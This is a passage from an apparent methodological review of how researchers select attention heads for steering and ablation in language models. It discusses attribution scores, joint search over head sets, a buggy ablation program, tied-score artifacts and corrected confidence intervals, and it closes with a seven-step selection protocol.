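The matrix $W_U$ turns the final residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vectors $p_+$ and $p_-$ contain the shares of correct and wrong answers, respectively, that begin with each token. The score $s_{l,h}$ therefore estimates how much a push of one standard deviation at the head favours the first tokens of correct answers over those of wrong ones.

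Suppose 60% of correct answers and 20% of wrong answers start with "To", while 10% of correct answers and 50% of wrong answers start with a dollar sign. All other openings are equally common in both groups, so they don't affect the result. If a push at one head raises the score of "To" by 0.5 and lowers the dollar sign's by 0.25, the head gets 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.3. If a push at another head raises both scores by 0.5, that head gets 0, though probes on the two heads could be equally accurate.

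The weakness comes from replacing $g$ with $u$. The two are closely related at the end of the network, because only a normalisation step and $W_U$ remain. But a vector added in layer 5 of 32 passes through 27 more layers, which may amplify it, change its direction or cancel it. An early head could therefore have a low score because it has little influence or because the score can't detect its influence. *COMPASS* says that the score ranks heads reliably within a layer but not across layers.

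The developers' remedy is to choose a band of layers first. They add up the positive head scores in each layer. The totals stay close to zero for about two thirds of the network, then rise sharply in the last few layers. Heads can come only from the final run of layers whose totals stay above 35% of the peak. The developers then try progressively narrower bands within this run on 300 tuning problems.

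This tuning helps to choose among late layers, but it can't show that late layers are better than early ones. The early layers were excluded for their low totals on the same score, which is a poor way to compare layers at different depths. The score is also computed only on the first token of the answer, so it may miss a head that begins to influence the answer halfway through.

### Heads chosen by attribution compared with random heads

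Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, used direct logit attribution to make models obey the developer's instructions (the system message) when a user contradicts them. For example, the system message might ask for an answer in English and the user for one in French. For each head $h$ and each word position $t$ in the prompt, they calculated

$$c_{h,t} = r_y^\top Q_h\,(a_{h,t}\,v_{h,t})$$

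Here $y$ is the first token the model will write, $r_y$ is the direction that raises that token's score, $a_{h,t}$ is the head's attention to position $t$, and $v_{h,t}$ is the vector the head takes from that position. They summed these contributions separately over the system's instruction and the user's, and chose the heads where the user's total was larger. At those heads, they multiplied the vectors from the system's instruction by 3.5 and those from the user's by 0.25.

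They also tried other choices of heads on Llama-3.1-8B. The table averages the results over four versions of the test.

| Heads edited | Obeyed the system message (%) | Collapsed into repetition (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | – |
| All heads | 83.0 | 0.29 |
| Chosen by direct logit attribution | 82.0 | 0.02 |
| Chosen by gradient times activation | 82.4 | 0.02 |
| A random half of all heads | 61.6 | 0.35 |
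| Only the heads that attribution rejected | 9.8 | 0.38 |

Editing the attribution-chosen heads worked far better than editing a random half of the model's heads. But Zeng and colleagues don't say that the random set matched the chosen one in number or layer. A random half would also contain about half of the chosen heads, and it produced almost three quarters of the improvement. Editing every head worked slightly better than editing only the chosen ones, so the main benefit of selection here was fewer collapsed answers, which were rare either way.

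The rejected heads had almost no effect, but this is weaker evidence that attribution found the right heads than it seems, because part of the result follows from how the edit works. Without steering, the model mostly follows the user, so the token $y$ is usually one the user wanted. At heads where the system's words contribute more to $y$ than the user's words do, strengthening the system's words tends to raise the score of the wrong token. The attribution score therefore selects heads where this particular edit should help. That is sensible for a practitioner, but a different edit might still work at the rejected heads.

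Gradient times activation did about as well as direct logit attribution, which suggests that ignoring later layers did little harm on this task. The experiment didn't include heads with the most accurate probes.

Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026) compared their selection rule in *Locus* with a probe ranking. They collected about 140 words that distinguish examples of a concept from other text, such as insults for toxicity. They then measured how much of each head's output they could rebuild from at most 50 of the directions that raise those words' scores. They selected the heads more than two standard deviations above the average, which gave 32 to 49 heads per model and task. ITI steered the same number of heads, chosen by probe accuracy.

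The full method, which also restricts the steering vector to the directions of the chosen words, beat ITI in eight of nine comparisons across three models and three tasks (reducing toxicity, making film reviews negative and reducing sycophancy). Without that restriction, the new way of choosing heads still beat ITI in seven of nine comparisons and lost the other two by less than one point on a 100-point scale.

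These comparisons favour output-based selection more than anything in the instruction study does, but they don't isolate the choice of heads. ITI often left the model's fluency almost unchanged, while the word-based selection reduced it a lot. On film reviews, Llama's perplexity, which rises when a model predicts ordinary text less well, went from 8.5 to 16.1 with the word-based heads and to 8.8 with ITI. Tallini and colleagues tuned both methods under the same limits on side effects, but they took the strengths for ITI from its original paper, so steering the probe-chosen heads more strongly might have narrowed the gap. They also did not steer random heads for comparison.

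A head can also get a high word-based score for writing words about the topic rather than the concept. In DeepSeek-7B, the highest-scoring head for the sentiment of film reviews wrote words such as "film", "movie" and "story", which relate to films whether or not the review is positive. Tallini and colleagues acknowledge that their method also doesn't suit concepts without a characteristic vocabulary.

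### Why the best heads may not form the best set

All the rankings so far score heads individually, but most edits change several heads together. Suppose a researcher can edit two heads out of five, with these gains in accuracy:

| Heads edited | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| A | 10 |
| B | 9 |
| C | 4 |
| D | 0 |
| E | 0 |
| A and B | 10 |
| A and C | 14 |
| D and E | 20 |

A and B have the same function, so editing B adds nothing once A has been edited. E depends on something D supplies, so editing only one of them doesn't help. For all other pairs, the gains add up. Top-K selection with $K=2$ picks A and B and gains 10 points. A greedy search picks the best head and then the head that adds most to it. It picks A and C and gains 14 points, but like top-K selection, it misses D and E.

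Trying every pair is possible in a small model, but the number of sets grows very quickly. GPT-2 medium has 384 heads, and there are more than $10^{50}$ ways to choose a tenth of them. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, therefore gave each head an adjustable setting $m_i$ between 0 and 1. At 0 the head works normally, at 1 it behaves as it would on a different prompt, and in between it mixes the two. They adjusted all the settings together by gradient descent to increase the effect on the output, while subtracting a penalty:

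$$\lambda_1 \sum_i m_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i m_i(1-m_i)$$

The $\lambda_1$ term discourages changing many heads. The $\lambda_2$ term is largest when the settings are at ½, so it pushes each one towards 0 or 1. Both penalties were raised gradually until few enough heads had settings above ½.

They tested this on gender stereotypes. In a sentence such as "The technician told the customer that she", they replaced each chosen head's attention pattern with the one it produces when "she" is changed to "he". Their score is the relative rise in the odds of an ending that goes against the stereotype, so 0.2 means a rise of 20%. The table shows results on one set of sentences, WinoGender.

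| Share of heads changed | GPT-2 medium, top-ranked | GPT-2 medium, joint search | Llama-3.2-1B, top-ranked | Llama-3.2-1B, joint search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.191 | 0.203 | 0.450 | 0.366 |
| 20% | 0.201 | 0.218 | 0.416 | 0.444 |
| 30% | 0.203 | 0.227 | 0.400 | 0.477 |
| 40% | 0.205 | 0.233 | 0.366 | 2.449 |

In GPT-2 medium, ranking heads by their individual effects worked almost as well as searching for a set of heads jointly. In Llama, the top-ranked set got worse as Yan and colleagues added heads, even though each added head was the next best by itself. At 40%, the best of 1,000 random sets scored 0.418 and beat the top-ranked set. At 10%, the ranking beat the joint search, which shows that the search can return an inferior set.

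The jump to 2.449 deserves some suspicion because the score has no upper limit, and changing 40% of a model's heads may distort its predictions in ways that have little to do with stereotypes. Yan and colleagues also use the same dataset for the search objective and the reported score. A search through so many sets can easily fit accidents of that dataset, so some of its advantage could disappear on new sentences.

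Joint search was fast, however. On GPT-2 medium, it took 1.6 minutes, while ranking every head took 2.8 minutes and a greedy search took almost six hours. Its speed advantage over ranking was greater in larger models.

Different sets of heads can also have nearly the same effect. Yan and colleagues changed a fifth of the heads in GPT-2 small, using another set of sentences. The heads chosen by the joint search scored 0.115 and the top-ranked heads scored 0.111, but the two sets shared only about 18 of their 29 heads (a Jaccard index of 0.44). These scores don't support the claim that either set is the place where the model stores its stereotypes.

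A better account of how components interact may not lead to a better choice. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) found that models of pairwise interactions predicted the effects of new interventions more accurately in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B, but didn't always lead to better choices of intervention.

### An ablation that removed the wrong numbers

Ranking components by measured effect requires code that changes the right part of the model. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a serious error while checking an existing program for ablating heads in GPT-2 small.

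Each of the 12 heads in a layer of that model produces 64 numbers, which the layer converts to 768 before adding the heads together. Ablating a head correctly means setting its 64 numbers to zero before the conversion. The faulty program instead zeroed 64 of the 768 numbers in the total. Each of those numbers contains contributions from all 12 heads, so the program removed a little of every head instead of the whole of one. It still ran without errors, and some "heads" seemed to matter much more than others.

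Huang compared the faulty and correct versions on a copying task. The prompt gives four random words and then repeats the first three, and the model has to supply the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects from the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. Two random lists of five would also share none about 84% of the time. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again shared no heads.

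Repeating the faulty measurement on new examples would probably not have revealed the problem. Deleting the same 64 numbers should have similar effects on similar prompts, so the wrong ranking could be very stable.

The choice of score matters too. GPT-2 small gets 99.5% of the copying examples right, so ablating a head could make the model much less confident without changing its accuracy. On a second task, simple addition, it gets 0.0% right, so no ablation can lower its accuracy. Huang therefore measured the drop in the log-probability of the right answer, which can change in both cases.

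With the correct program, Huang ranked the heads on 100 copying examples and again on 100 others. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.974. On the second hundred, removing one of the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. Sets of five random heads averaged 0.029, and sets matched by layer averaged 0.051. None of the 1,000 sets of either kind reached 0.412.

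The comparison with random heads adds less than it seems to, because when two rankings agree this closely, the top five from one half will almost certainly beat random heads in the other half. The layer-matched comparison is more useful because three of the top five are in the first layer, and it shows that the other heads there matter much less. Both comparisons average the effects of removing heads one at a time, so they don't show what happens when all five are removed together.

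Huang also tested whether the five heads matter specifically for copying. Removing them hurt addition too, and the extra damage to copying was only 0.139. Random sets reached or exceeded that difference 7.8% of the time. In a rerun with 500 examples per task, which Huang had committed in advance to reporting, the difference fell to 0.056, and random sets did so 27.4% of the time. The five heads may be important for processing text in general. In DistilGPT2, the top heads did matter more for copying than for addition (p = 0.001).

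Addition is a weak comparison because GPT-2 small can't do it. A lower probability for an answer the model would never give is little evidence that a real ability was damaged. A task the model performs well but that doesn't involve copying would better test whether the heads are specific to copying.

### Choosing heads by behaviour before probing them

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) reverses the usual order by first choosing heads through ablation and then training probes on them. The study covers three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and five kinds of question (arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times), with questions about facts as a further control.

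A head scored well if removing it hurt performance on one kind of question more than on any other, so the ranking included a test of specificity. This method gave a clean set of five heads in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and question type. Probes on the combined output of the chosen heads identified the kind of question with 76% to 93% accuracy.

The selection didn't use probe scores, so it didn't favour heads that scored well by chance. But probes can also reach high accuracy at many heads that a model doesn't depend on, so these accuracies would be more informative if compared with the accuracy at heads that failed the ablation test.

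Quirke also tested whether the chosen heads carry the requested operation. Removing five heads from Qwen2.5-7B made the model worse at questions about adding and subtracting clock times. Restoring the most important head's normal activation at the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then copied that head's activation from other questions into a subtraction question. An activation from an addition question raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but one from another subtraction question raised it by 1.34. The first increase therefore doesn't show that the head stores "add", and the head seems to carry general information about the prompt.

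Quirke ran the full test on roughly eight of the 15 combinations of model and calculation type and found no clean transfer of an operation in any of them. The method did detect transferable information in some other settings, including known function vectors, but it might still miss the kind of information that attention heads carry. At the least, a head can be necessary for a task and easy to read without storing what its label suggests.

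### Lists that agree because of tied scores

Researchers sometimes support a list of heads by finding the same heads in a second model. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show how tied scores can create this agreement. They trained transformers with 1,024 heads to predict the next step of short logical proofs, fixing 75% of the weights at zero in one model and none in the other. From each model, they extracted the components that seemed to support the predictions, counted the connections that ran through each head's attention, and kept the ten heads with the highest counts.

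On proofs that both models solved, the two lists had a Jaccard index of 0.666. But many heads had the same count, and the program broke ties in numerical order, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the index fell to 0.028. The probe rankings in *RealControlBench* would be vulnerable to the same mistake, because hundreds of heads are tied at 100%.

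A high overlap also needs to be compared with a random baseline. When Sheng and Fu extracted connections twice from the same model, the overlap was between 0.78 and 0.80, but random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77.

### Intervals for a thousand interventions

A measured effect has a margin of error, and the margin has to allow for the number of heads the researcher searched. For a score between 0 and 1, Asiaee gives an interval that extends

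$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

on either side of the average over $n$ independent prompts. It misses the true average with a probability of at most $\delta$. To cover $M$ heads at once, the researcher can apply a Bonferroni correction and replace $\delta$ with $\delta/M$. All $M$ intervals then hold together with the stated confidence, so the interval for whichever head comes top is also valid.

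Researchers often watch results as they arrive and stop once an effect looks convincing, which makes ordinary intervals too narrow. Asiaee corrects for this with a smaller $\delta$ at each step, $6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$, so that the total chance of an error stays below $\delta$ however often the researcher looks. The table shows how many percentage points a 95% interval extends on either side.

| Prompts per head | One head named in advance | 1,024 heads | 1,024 heads, with repeated checking |
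|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 | 23.0 | 31.9 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 7.3 | 11.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.8 |

Correcting for 1,024 heads makes the intervals only about 70% wider. The number of prompts matters much more. If patching a head restores 5% of a behaviour, 1,000 prompts per head are too few to distinguish that effect from zero in a search of this size. 10,000 would be enough, but would require about 10 million runs of the model.

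These intervals are cautious because they allow for the most variable scores possible. Asiaee also describes intervals that adapt to the variation in the data, which needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in the experiments. Another option is to rank all the heads using little compute and retest only the best 48 on new prompts. The correction then covers only those 48 heads. Testing each on 1,000 prompts takes 48,000 runs and gives an interval of 6.1 points on either side.

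### A protocol for selecting heads

These steps apply to rankings by either probe accuracy or influence. Researchers need all of them to support a localisation claim, but can skip some if they only want a working edit.

1. Test the intervention before ranking anything. Huang's program checks that an ablation sets the right 64 numbers to zero, leaves the other heads' numbers alone and restores the original output when switched off. More data can't correct an edit in the wrong place.

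2. Use separate data for ranking, tuning and testing. *COMPASS* does this on GSM8K, with 1,600 problems for the ranking and directions, 300 for choosing layers and strength, and the benchmark's own test set for the result. Otherwise, the reported score benefits from every setting the researcher tried.

3. Compare the chosen heads with random sets of the same size from the same layers, and tune the strength separately for each set, because one fixed strength can favour the chosen heads. Leave the chosen heads out of the draw. In *COMPASS*, the best band for Llama in the comparison of layers was the final layer alone, and eight heads drawn from its 32 would include two of the chosen eight on average. At least 19 random sets are necessary for a p-value of 0.05. With five strengths and 300 tuning questions, that means 28,500 answers. For a localisation claim, each set also needs its own optimised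 vector, because ITI's recipe produces poor vectors at heads with poor probes.

4. Test a random sample of low-ranked heads in the same way as the top ones. A ranking can't reveal its own omissions, and even a clean sample leaves room for some. If 48 of 1,024 heads are chosen and none of 60 others drawn at random has a large effect, about 46 of the untested heads could still have one, at 95% confidence. A sample of 200 lowers that to about 13.

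5. Publish the scores of all the heads, including how many tie at the cut-off and how the program breaks the ties. The full distribution shows whether the chosen heads stand out and how the list would change with a different cut-off.

6. Correct the intervals for every head, layer and setting in the search, or retest a short list on new data and correct for that list. If several people looked at the results before the experiment ended, use intervals that allow for repeated checking.

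7. Keep the claim within the search. When Yan and colleagues put attention heads and MLP neurons into the same search, it chose almost nothing but neurons. A search limited to heads could never have shown this, so it can't establish that a behaviour resides in attention. It can support a statement such as "among this model's attention heads, on these prompts, removing these 12 lowers the score more than removing 12 others from the same layers".
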